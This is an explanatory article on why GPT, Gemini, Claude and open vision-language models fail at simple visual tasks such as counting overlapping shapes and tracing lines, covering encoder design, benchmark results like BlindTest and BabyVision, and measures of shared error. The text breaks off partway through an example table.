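# Why GPT, Gemini, Claude and Open Vision-Language Models Fail at the Same Simple Visual Tasks

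## How a vision-language model gets from an image to an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are VLMs, as are open models such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL and Idefics, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. People use VLMs to read charts, screenshots, scanned forms and photographs, and the models score high on many benchmarks for this kind of work. But they have scored low on some visual tasks that people find easy, such as counting overlapping shapes, following a line through crossings and telling whether two circles touch. Models from competing developers have tended to do badly on the same tasks.

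*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of such tasks made from lines, circles, squares and letters. In the line-crossing task, each image shows two thin coloured line plots on a white square. Each plot has two straight segments connecting points at the left edge, the middle and the right edge, with the heights of the points taken from an invisible 12 × 12 grid. The model has to say whether the plots cross zero, one or two times. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, and the four commercial models tested in 2024 averaged 57%. Following the image through a model whose design is public helps show where such an answer can go wrong.

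### From pixels to visual tokens

Like most open VLMs, Qwen3-VL has a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language model (Alibaba's Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Suppose it receives the line plot at 768 × 768 pixels with the question "how many times do the lines cross?"

The software first sets the image size. Some models fit every image into one fixed square, while Qwen3-VL accepts varying resolutions and produces more vectors (lists of numbers) for larger images. The software then cuts the image into small square patches. Qwen3-VL's encoder comes from SigLIP 2, a family Google released in 2025 with patch sizes including 14 and 16 pixels. With 16-pixel patches, the example image becomes a 48 × 48 grid of 2,304 patches. Each patch becomes a vector, together with a code for its position in the grid.

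The vision encoder passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, the vector for each patch takes in information from the others, so the vector for a patch containing part of a red line can also encode where that line goes next. The encoder still outputs one vector per patch.

A projection layer converts the patch vectors into vectors like those the language model learned from text, which have a different length. In Qwen3-VL, a small two-layer network does this and also compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one, so the 2,304 patches become 576 visual tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels.

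Each visual token covers a width of 32 pixels, which is coarse compared with the drawing. The thinner lines in BlindTest are 0.5% of the image's width, about 4 pixels here, and one cell of the invisible grid is 64 pixels wide, or two tokens. Where the lines run close together or meet at a shallow angle, both can lie inside the same token for some distance, and that token's vector then has to encode whether they touch. Large models use vectors thousands of numbers long, so there is room for this detail, but training may not lead the model to encode it.

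The visual tokens and the words of the question then enter the language model as one sequence. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks from the likely ones to produce an answer, such as "1". Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. This gives low-level visual detail a second path into the model.

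The order of training also matters. The Qwen Team started with an existing encoder and language model, froze both, and trained only the projection layer on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more. So the encoder had learned what to record about an image well before it was connected to this language model.

### Contrastive pretraining and what captions leave out

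Most encoders in open VLMs learned from captions, by a method called contrastive pretraining. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the public web and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first tried to make a network predict each caption word by word, but this was slow because the text that accompanies a picture on the web can be almost anything. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption as a whole.

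An image encoder turns each image into a vector and a text encoder does the same for each caption. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. For a batch of $N$ true pairs, training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
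$$

The first term is small when image $i$ is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is small when caption $i$ is much closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$, which the network also learns, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. SigLIP, a later encoder, classifies each image-caption pair independently as a match or not, but it also learns by matching images to captions.

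If the line plot is in such a batch with the caption "sales of two products, 2015 to 2020", nearly all the other captions will be about things such as dogs, kitchens and football matches. To find the right caption, the encoder has to detect that the picture is a line chart and perhaps read a word in the legend. The number of crossings would help only if the caption mentioned it and another image in the batch fitted the rest of the caption equally well, and each of these will be rare.

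Web captions contain little of this kind of detail anyway. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) describes the caption data that VLMs learn from as short alt-texts, the descriptions that web pages attach to images. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues add that the exact size and position of a circle on a white canvas are hard even for a person to put into words. Someone might write "two circles side by side", but hardly anyone would add that the gap between them is a twentieth of their diameter, a gap size that BlindTest includes.

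The encoder may still keep this detail, since the contrastive loss does not penalise it, even though it rewards it little. The loss also acts on a single vector for the whole image, whereas a VLM such as Qwen3-VL uses the vectors of the separate patches, where more detail may survive. Developers also no longer rely on raw alt-text alone. The Qwen Team had an earlier model rewrite web captions to include object attributes and spatial layout, and added data for locating and counting objects. This should help, but the material reached the encoder only after its contrastive pretraining, and a sentence about layout is still much less precise than is needed to describe a gap of a few pixels.

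### Late fusion, and training on images and text from the start

In the route described above, the encoder runs once, without the question, so it would produce the same 576 visual tokens if the question were about the colour of the lines. This design is called late fusion, and it is why Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected VLMs to struggle on BlindTest. A person who hears the question can look again at the place where the lines meet, but the model can only use what the encoder has already recorded about the crossing.

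An alternative is to train on images and text together from the beginning, which many researchers call early fusion, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for models with no separate image encoder. The researchers trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion, which keeps a separate encoder. Among models with fewer parameters, early fusion did better.

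Liew and colleagues use "early fusion" to describe only when images enter training. Their early-fusion model gets images from the first training step, and their late-fusion model gets them after a period of text-only training, but both still use a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. With a fixed amount of data, adding images late lowered the loss on image captions but hurt performance on text. The caption advantage shrank roughly with the square root of model size and did not improve scores on vision benchmarks. Their largest model had 3.5 billion parameters, so how far the trend continues in larger models is a guess.

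A model trained on images from its first step may still encode each image without access to the question. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of Qwen3.5, a newer Qwen model, attributes part of the model's versatility to "early text-vision fusion" but does not describe the vision encoder. The announcement therefore does not show whether Qwen3.5 uses late fusion in the sense that matters for the line plot.

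### What a linear probe can and cannot show

When a VLM gives the wrong number of crossings, either the encoder's vectors lacked the information or the language model failed to use it. Researchers try to tell these apart with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, run it on images for which they know the right answer, and train a very simple classifier on the vectors that come out. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the lines cross at all, the classifier is

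$$
p(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)
$$

where $h$ is the encoder's vector, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the only things that training adjusts. The researchers then measure its accuracy on images that they held back. A weighted sum is too simple to do much visual work of its own, so if the probe succeeds, the information was in the vectors already and in a form that is easy to read out.

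A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A successful probe can also mislead if the images differ in some other way. For example, if the crossing plots were steeper on average, the classifier might be detecting slope rather than crossings.

Even when a probe can read the information from the encoder's output, the language model may not use it. The probe has labelled examples of one task and direct access to the encoder, while the language model gets the same vectors through the projection layer and has one set of weights for every question. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the image and check whether the answer changes. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about and found cases where a probe could detect the blur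 but the answer mostly stayed the same.

### What developers disclose about encoders and training data

The encoders in open models are usually documented. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 (*Counting Circuits*, 2026), and Idefics3 uses an encoder from the first SigLIP family, according to Zhang. Qwen2.5-VL has a custom vision transformer that handles varying resolutions. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team instead took the published SigLIP 2 weights and trained them further. InternVL's developers built their own encoder, InternViT.

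There are fewer independent families of vision encoders than their names suggest. Versions of SigLIP 2 take the first nine places in the rankings of *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which gives developers a good reason to choose the same encoder. Encoders can also be related through their training data. OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP, learned from LAION-2B, a collection of two billion web images with captions. According to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), the makers of LAION-2B had filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP, so OpenCLIP never trained on the images and captions that CLIP scored as bad matches.

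The commercial developers publish much less. OpenAI's developer guide explains how images are sized and billed. GPT-6 Astra covers an image with 32-pixel patches, so the line plot needs 576, the same as the number of visual tokens in the Qwen3-VL example. For the older GPT-4o, the unit is a 512-pixel tile, and the plot needs four. OpenAI doesn't name an encoder in the guide, and the billing unit may not match the patch size inside the network.

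Anthropic is more direct about the patches. Its *Vision* guide states that Claude processes images in blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which counts as one visual token. The line plot therefore comes to 784 tokens. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains resizing in enough detail to work out what happens to a particular image. BlindTest's largest line plots, at 1,152 pixels, exceed the limit for Claude models before version 4.7 and shrink to 1,092 pixels, a loss of about 5% in each direction, which is too little to explain a miscounted crossing. Anthropic does not name an encoder there either.

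OpenAI warns users that its models have trouble with precise spatial localisation, such as identifying chess positions, and may give approximate counts. Anthropic warns that Claude's coordinates are approximate and its counts are not always precise, especially for many small objects.

Google has published an image encoder, SigLIP, that others use. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the newer version beat the first in a VLM built on Gemma 2, one of Google's open language models. Gemini plausibly contains a similar encoder, but this is an inference. Google has presented Gemini as multimodal from the start of training, which describes the order of training, not an encoder.

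The companies describe their training data by category. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of this data. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, video and audio. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public sources, partners, human writers and synthetic data. In the summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports using text and images that its crawlers collected between March 2024 and July 2026. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which Anthropic describes the models' training and testing, also lists public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models.

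AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside evaluation, scored the completeness of Anthropic's summary at 18 out of 100 for public data sources and 40 for crawled data. Such broad disclosures show that GPT and Claude both learned from web images, but not whether they learned from the same images or similar captions. The claim that either model contains a CLIP-like encoder is inferred by analogy with the open models.

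A failure in every model family could therefore come from any stage the families share. The encoder may lose the detail, or training on web data may never have required it. A design that encodes the image before the question arrives may be unable to capture it, or the detail may reach the language model and go unused.

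## What the benchmarks found across GPT, Gemini, Claude and open models

### BlindTest and its seven tasks

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues ran BlindTest in 2024 on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Counting line crossings was one of seven tasks. In the other six, the models had to:

- say whether two filled circles touch or overlap
- name the letter inside a red oval drawn over a word
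- count overlapping circles or pentagons, from five to nine of them
- count squares nested inside one another, from two to five of them
- count the rows and columns of a grid
- count the single-coloured paths between two stations on a small subway map

The researchers drew new images for all of these instead of using opticians' charts, because GPT-4o already did very well on such charts and models may have seen published tests during training. The charts mostly show separate symbols, while the shapes in BlindTest touch, overlap, nest or lie close together.

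| Task (accuracy, %) | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 33.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | 43.4 | 75.4 |
| Two circles | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| Circled letter | 5.8 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Overlapping circles | 20.0 | 41.3 | 20.3 | 29.8 | 66.5 |
| Overlapping pentagons | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 1.9 | 77.7 |
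| Nested squares | 25.0 | 55.8 | 87.1 | 65.0 | 92.1 |
| Grid rows and columns | 4.6 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 74.3 |
| Subway paths | 33.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 58.2 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.84%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.48%, GPT-4o 50.23% and Claude 3 Sonnet 45.73%, where guessing would score 24%. No model solved any task completely, and the ranking changes from task to task. Of the four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the two-circle task and worst on counting overlapping circles. The two Claude models, released less than four months apart, differ by 76 points on pentagons, so one model's score is a poor guide to its family.

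To check whether presentation caused the errors, the researchers worded each question in two ways and varied the image size, the line thickness and, for some tasks, the colours. None of these changes brought a model to 100%. Making the image three times as wide barely changed the scores on line crossings and on the two circles. Wording mattered for some models. When the question used "touching" instead of "overlapping", Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 86% to 95%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed near 94%.

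The paper compares the models with a human score of 100%, which it expected but did not measure. That expectation seems safe for most of the images, but perhaps not all. In the smallest images, the narrowest gap between two circles is about 3 pixels wide, and people may disagree about whether circles that meet at a single point "overlap".

Many of the wrong answers were near misses. When a model named the wrong circled letter, it usually picked one next to it, even though it could spell the whole word with the oval in place. Counts of grid rows and columns were often off by one or two. Putting a word in every cell raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 60% to 89%. The words may help because they make each cell distinct, or because tables in documents usually contain text.

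All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six circles every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to nearly zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted the larger sets, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. The circles are arranged like the Olympic logo, which has five rings, and the researchers concluded that the models were biased towards that familiar number. Researchers call this kind of bias, which comes from training data rather than the image, a language prior. The models defaulted to five much less often with pentagons, which have no famous logo. The low scores on circles therefore reflect both trouble separating the shapes and a bias towards five.

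Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also tested eight open models from the LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-3.5 and InternVL-2 families, which did worse than the commercial models. Two of the smallest scored between 33% and 38% on line crossings, little better than guessing.

### What changes when the shapes move apart

The models may have scored low simply because they didn't understand the questions or couldn't count as high as nine. To check, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues made easier versions of the same images and kept the questions as they were. They put one to three spaces between the letters of each word, moved the overlapping shapes apart in steps, and redrew the subway maps with straighter paths.

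Accuracy rose in most cases, sometimes to nearly 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons, where Claude 3 Sonnet gained 91 points and GPT-4o gained 22. With three extra spaces between letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the circled letter correctly 95% of the time. It named a neighbouring letter in only 12 of its 40 remaining errors. In the other 28, it read the oval as part of the letter, such as reading "a" as "@", or mistook a "q" for a "g".

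So these models understood the questions, and most could count that far. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro kept undercounting sets of more than six shapes, no matter how far apart they were.

Space between shapes probably helps because each shape is then a closed outline surrounded by white, and the model only has to count them. When two circles overlap, the model has to work out which arc belongs to which circle, sometimes within a single patch. Coarse patches are probably not the whole explanation, though, since larger images clearly helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet on overlapping shapes.

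The subway map results are harder to interpret. Straighter paths raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 30 points but GPT-4o's by only 2. Straightening a path also removes both turns and crossings, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### BabyVision: 22 types of puzzle

BlindTest covers a narrow range of drawings, and the models it tested are now more than two years old. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in January 2026 on 388 puzzles of 22 types. The puzzles cover fine visual differences, tracking lines and paths, three-dimensional structure, and visual patterns.

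To build the BabyVision benchmark, the researchers consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example images, searched the web for similar ones and collected about 4,000 candidates. An annotator wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable image. Two experts then independently checked every item, and the researchers dropped any still in dispute after revision. Because the images come from the web, some models may have seen them in training, but this would tend to raise their scores.

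The researchers ran each model at its highest reasoning setting, if it had one, and averaged its scores over several runs. Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 22.2%.

| Task (accuracy, %) | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | InternVL3.5-241B |
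|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 3D Blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 6.1 |
| Find the Same | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 23.5 | 9.8 |
| Find the Different | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Connect the Lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Lines Observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Logic Patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 26.2 |

All the model families do poorly at counting 3D blocks. The model must count the cubes in a stack, including those hidden behind or beneath others. Adults scored 100%, while the best model in the main comparison, Gemini, scored 20.5%. A version of Qwen3-VL-235B without extended reasoning averaged 21.2% in an additional test. The percentages imply a set of 22 images, so the two models' scores differ by less than one correct answer.

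Scores varied widely between model families on Lines Observation, in which the model must follow curves through intersections. Gemini scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, InternVL3.5 and several others scored zero. Judging by the percentages, the task has only nine images, so the exact figures mean little, but a model that fails all nine in every run is clearly doing worse than one that solves seven or eight.

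A trait shared by all VLMs could explain why they all fail to count blocks, but it can't by itself explain why Gemini can follow curves that Claude can't. At least part of the failure to follow curves must depend on how particular developers build or train their models.

Gemini also lacks a general skill at following lines. On Connect the Lines, a related task, it scored 13.2%, less than half GPT-5.2's score and below the 24.6% of KimiVL-A3B, an open model that came last on the benchmark overall. A model can apparently handle one kind of tangled drawing and fail on another that looks much the same to a person.

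### Four ways to fail on BabyVision

Chen and colleagues read through the models' written reasoning and described four types of failure, each with an example from Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The first is the loss of fine detail. Gemini had to find the piece that fits a hole in a figure made of hexagons. It described the candidates in phrases such as a "shoulder" on one side or a narrow "neck", and chose one whose outline didn't match the hole. A person can compare the two outlines without describing them.

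The second, which they call a loss of manifold identity, is that the model loses track of the line it is following. In the example, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini matched the newspaper to the right bin but swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core, probably because it changed lines at a crossing.

The third type is a failure of spatial imagination, in which the model can't construct a solid object from a flat drawing. When asked for the side view of a block structure, Gemini reasoned in words about the height of each column, arrived at a profile of 4, 4, 3 and 2, and picked the wrong picture.

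The last is a failure to work out a visual rule from a few examples. Given a series of octagons with coloured segments, Gemini identified that the brown pair moved round two positions each time and chose an answer that fitted this movement, but it missed the change in the structure of the whole figure.

Chen and colleagues trace all four types to a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that the models translate what they see into language before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever words cannot express. The examples fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. The language model also receives visual tokens directly, which can contain detail that no sentence does. The researchers also don't report how often each type occurs in each model, so four examples from Gemini can't establish that GPT and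 Claude go wrong in the same way.

### How the models compare with children and adults

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with children, using much less data than in the comparison with adults. They gave a 20-question subset to 20 children each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. All the children came from a single school population and had one 45-minute class period to finish. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

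Each of the 20 questions is worth five points, so Gemini trailed the six-year-olds by about four questions. The paper's abstract reports Gemini's 49.7% on the full benchmark alongside the claim that it lags behind six-year-olds, but the children never took the full benchmark. The result supports the view that many of the puzzles are easy for young children, but the test is too small to assign a model a mental age.

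*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a longer test, with ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each. The tasks include reading clocks, finding a shape hidden in a web of lines, putting jigsaw pieces together, tracing paths through spiral mazes, and searching a scrambled grid for numbers in ascending order. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 67.33 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.51. GPT-4o scored 40.05, close to the best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at 38.58. *KidVis* tested 20 models, none of them from the Claude family.

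The tasks cover six visual abilities, and tracking was the hardest for the leading models. GPT-5 scored 48.00 on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.67, compared with 95.78 for the children. The best open model reached 32.67. Both commercial models did best on visual memory, with 82.00 and 81.33 respectively. The six ability scores overlap because each task counts towards two abilities, as the number-search grid does for tracking and concentration. One of the ten tasks involves counting body parts on altered animals and people, where a language prior can produce the wrong answer even if the image is clear.

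The human baseline in KidVis came from only three children. Their scores show that some six- and seven-year-olds find the questions easy, and the 28-point gap with GPT-5 is unlikely to disappear with a larger group. But three children can't represent their age group, and small differences between their scores on the six abilities are not meaningful.

Adults don't score near 100% on every task. In BabyVision they averaged 78% on working out how a flat pattern folds into a cube and 80% on Find the Same, which involves spotting identical figures among similar ones. Some of those items are hard, or perhaps ambiguous even though two experts approved them. A low model score on these two tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a missing basic ability than a low score on Lines Observation, where adults made no mistakes.

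*StateSight* (2026) deals with this problem by sorting 60 of its items by how many people got them right. Its three tasks involve reconstructing a hidden spatial arrangement from a clean image. GPT-5.5 scored 59.3%, 33.3% and 28.3% on them, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.3%, 18.7% and 7.3%. People scored about 81%, 69% and 64%. The gap is still wide, but people failed the second and third tasks about a third of the time, so those tasks are not easy for people either.

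*GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested people and models on different tasks. The models had to locate targets on a computer screen from descriptions of their position, giving a point inside the right box. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 31–32%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 24% and 31%. People scored 96.9%, but they only had to choose between two candidates, so the true gap could be much smaller than 65 points.

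### Left, right, above and nearer

Judging the relative position of two objects has become much easier for models than tracing lines or counting blocks. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), people averaged 95.43% on a set of simple perception tasks, compared with 56.81% for GPT-5-mini and 55.58% for Gemini. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 68.71%. But almost all the models scored highest on spatial relationships.

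Even small open models can identify spatial relations almost perfectly when the image contains only isolated shapes. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify one shape as left or right of another, or above or below it. Qwen3-VL-8B made no errors and Gemma 3 4B scored 98–99%, but the larger Pixtral 12B scored only 55–63%. On What'sUp, an older set of photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 88% and Gemma to 62%. Ordinary photographs evidently add difficulty even for models that can tell left from right with isolated shapes.

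BLINK is the most widely used test of such judgements. It turns 14 classic computer-vision tasks into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, and people score 95.7% overall, according to Chen and colleagues. In its relative-depth task, two points in a photograph are marked A and B, and the model must choose the one closer to the camera. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) explains that people answer questions of this kind at a glance, without outside knowledge.

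The newest GPT and Gemini models now do well on both of BLINK's spatial tasks. *Space-X* (2026) presents an agent system built on existing models and also reports the models' scores without it. On spatial relations, GPT-6 Sol scored 84.6%, GPT-6 Astra 90.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 93.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 94.4%. On relative depth, Argon scored 96.8% and the other three all scored 92.7%. The comparison doesn't include Claude.

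BLINK's sets for spatial relations and relative depth are small, with 143 and 124 questions respectively, according to *Why Far Looks Up* (2026). A score of 92.7% on relative depth therefore means 115 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 96%. BLINK can no longer reliably separate the best models from each other or from people.

Other benchmarks show a similar rise, with some exceptions. In mid-2025, GPT-4o scored 78% on position and 85% on depth in *LRR-Bench* (2025) when it reasoned before answering. The largest InternVL 2.5 model tested scored 84% and 62%. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) tested successive GPT models on the same questions, and accuracy on relative position rose from 77% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5 and 93% for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 90%. But on questions about distance, GPT-6 Astra scored only 27%, and none of the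 models tested did well.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, found the same unevenness across eight benchmarks. GPT-5 matched people at measurement and at judging the relative positions of objects in view, though Cai and colleagues noticed that it still made mistakes about position when perspective distorted the picture. It was far behind people at imagining another viewpoint and reconstructing an object's shape. On a scale adjusted so that guessing scores zero, people averaged 86 across the benchmarks, GPT-5 43, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 and InternVL3-78B 26.

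Longer questions about ordinary photographs remain harder too. Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, asked yes-or-no questions that often combine several relations, most commonly left and right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.9%, GPT-5.4 scored 72.2%, and the open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM families scored between 78% and 81%. Always answering "yes" would score 63%. The paper gives no human accuracy for comparison. The correct answers come from existing annotations of the photographs, so some of the models' apparent mistakes could be errors in the annotations.

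### When the picture misleads

A high score on photographs doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. A model could do well by treating the picture as flat, because in most pictures the taller shape belongs to the taller object, and objects that touch in the picture usually touch in reality.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests models on computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. One scene asks whether a pink cube could pass between two other objects. The cube is nearer the camera, so it is 132 pixels wide in the image, while the gap is only 60. In the scene's own units, the gap is 1.85 wide and the cube 1.12, so the cube would fit easily. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not. When Dan gave them a map of the same scene from above, all three answered correctly.

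The benchmark covers five relations: whether one object is closer than another, is taller than another, touches another, stands between two others, or fits through the gap between them. For each relation, Dan chose a cue that a model could read off the flat picture, such as the number of pixels an object covers, and balanced the items so that the cue gives the right answer exactly half the time. The shortcut gap is then

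$$
g = P(M = Y \mid H = Y) - P(M = Y \mid H \neq Y)
$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $M$ the model's answer and $H$ the answer that the flat cue suggests. A model that relies only on the cue has a gap of 100 points, and a model that always recovers the real layout has a gap of zero.

At low reasoning effort, the three models scored 76–86% overall, with gaps of 18 to 37 points. On the medium difficulty level, GPT-5.5 answered 96% of items correctly when the cue helped and 61% when it was misleading. Grok 4.7 had similar results to these three, while the other models, including Qwen3-VL-235B, scored lower. The leading models had no trouble with the relations themselves, answering 99–100% of the items correctly when given the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation.

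Some of the gap has other causes. In every item where the cue for "touching" is misleading, another object hides the point of contact, which also makes the item harder. The misleading items for "between" include borderline cases. Without these two relations, the gaps shrink to between 7 and 29 points. Each relation has only 120 items per difficulty level, so the result for a single relation is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

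Dan also found gaps of 10 to 22 points on real photographs in which the object lower in the frame was the farther one. When Dan had the models draw the scenes from above, Claude Opus 5.5's drawings corrected for depth only partly, about as much as human observers of real scenes do. GPT-5.5's drawings stayed close to a copy of the picture. The three leading models all tend to follow the picture, but to quite different degrees.

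### The results by kind of failure

The benchmarks below used different models at different times, so a higher score in one row doesn't make that task the easier one.

| Kind of failure | Families tested | Accuracy | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting line crossings | GPT, Gemini, Claude, LLaVA, Phi, InternVL | Commercial models 42–75%; guessing 33% | 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues |
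| Counting overlapping circles | GPT, Gemini, Claude, LLaVA, Phi, InternVL | Commercial models 20–66%; guessing 20% | 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues |
| Counting partly hidden blocks | GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen, InternVL and others | All models 3–21%; adults 100% | January 2026, Chen and colleagues |
| Following curves through intersections | GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen, InternVL and others | Gemini 83%, GPT 56%, Claude 0%, best open model 7%; adults 100% | January 2026, Chen and colleagues |
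| Finding identical figures among similar ones | GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen, InternVL and others | All models 2–27%; adults 80% | January 2026, Chen and colleagues |
| Visual tracking | GPT, Gemini, Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA, Gemma and others | GPT-5 48%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51%, best open model 33%; three children 96% | January 2026, Wang and colleagues |
| Spatial relations in photographs (BLINK) | GPT, Gemini | 85–94% | November 2026, *Space-X* |
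| Spatial relations when the picture misleads | GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen and others | GPT, Gemini and Claude 18–37 points lower than when the picture helps | November 2026, Dan |

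## Whether the models make the same mistakes

### Shared difficulty and shared error

GPT, Gemini, Claude and the open models do poorly on many of the same tasks, but they may still make different mistakes. For example, if three models count seven overlapping circles as 5, 6 and 9, they all fail the task but give different wrong answers. They would be making the same mistake if they all answered 5.

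The cause of an error is easier to infer when models give the same wrong answer than when their wrong answers differ. If three models all miscount a set of circles as 5, that suggests something pushed them towards that number, perhaps the Olympic logo in their training data. Three different wrong answers suggest only that none of the models could count the circles, and each may have failed for a different reason.

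Low average scores show only that the models find the same tasks difficult. Two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right may fail on the same 40 questions or on two separate sets of 40. Very low scores guarantee some overlap. On BabyVision, GPT-5.2 got about 66% of the answers wrong and Claude Opus 4.5 about 86%, so on average their failures must overlap on at least half of the questions. But any two models with those scores would have at least that much overlap.

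Classifying the errors also doesn't show whether the models fail on the same questions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) attributes 23.8% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers to limited visual precision, and 23.0% of the wrong answers that Claude Opus 5.5 explained in text. The percentages could be this close even if the two models never missed the same question.

Models with similar scores can also behave very differently. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared how two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and SmolVLM2-500M, described photographs. Qwen scored 91.0% and SmolVLM2 scored 92.2% under a lenient rule that accepted any caption with one matching content word. Erol then asked both models whether an object that was plainly in the photograph was absent. SmolVLM2 wrongly said yes every time, and Qwen did so 14% of the time.

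### Measuring the overlap

To measure overlap, researchers need each model's answer to every item. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used such data to compare image classifiers with people. Their measure, error consistency, is how often two models are right and wrong on the same items, corrected for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

$$
\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}
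$$

Here $o$ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement $e$ is what that share would be if the two models made errors independently. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

For example, suppose two models are each 60% accurate on 100 items and are both wrong on 30 of them.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
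|---|---|---|---|
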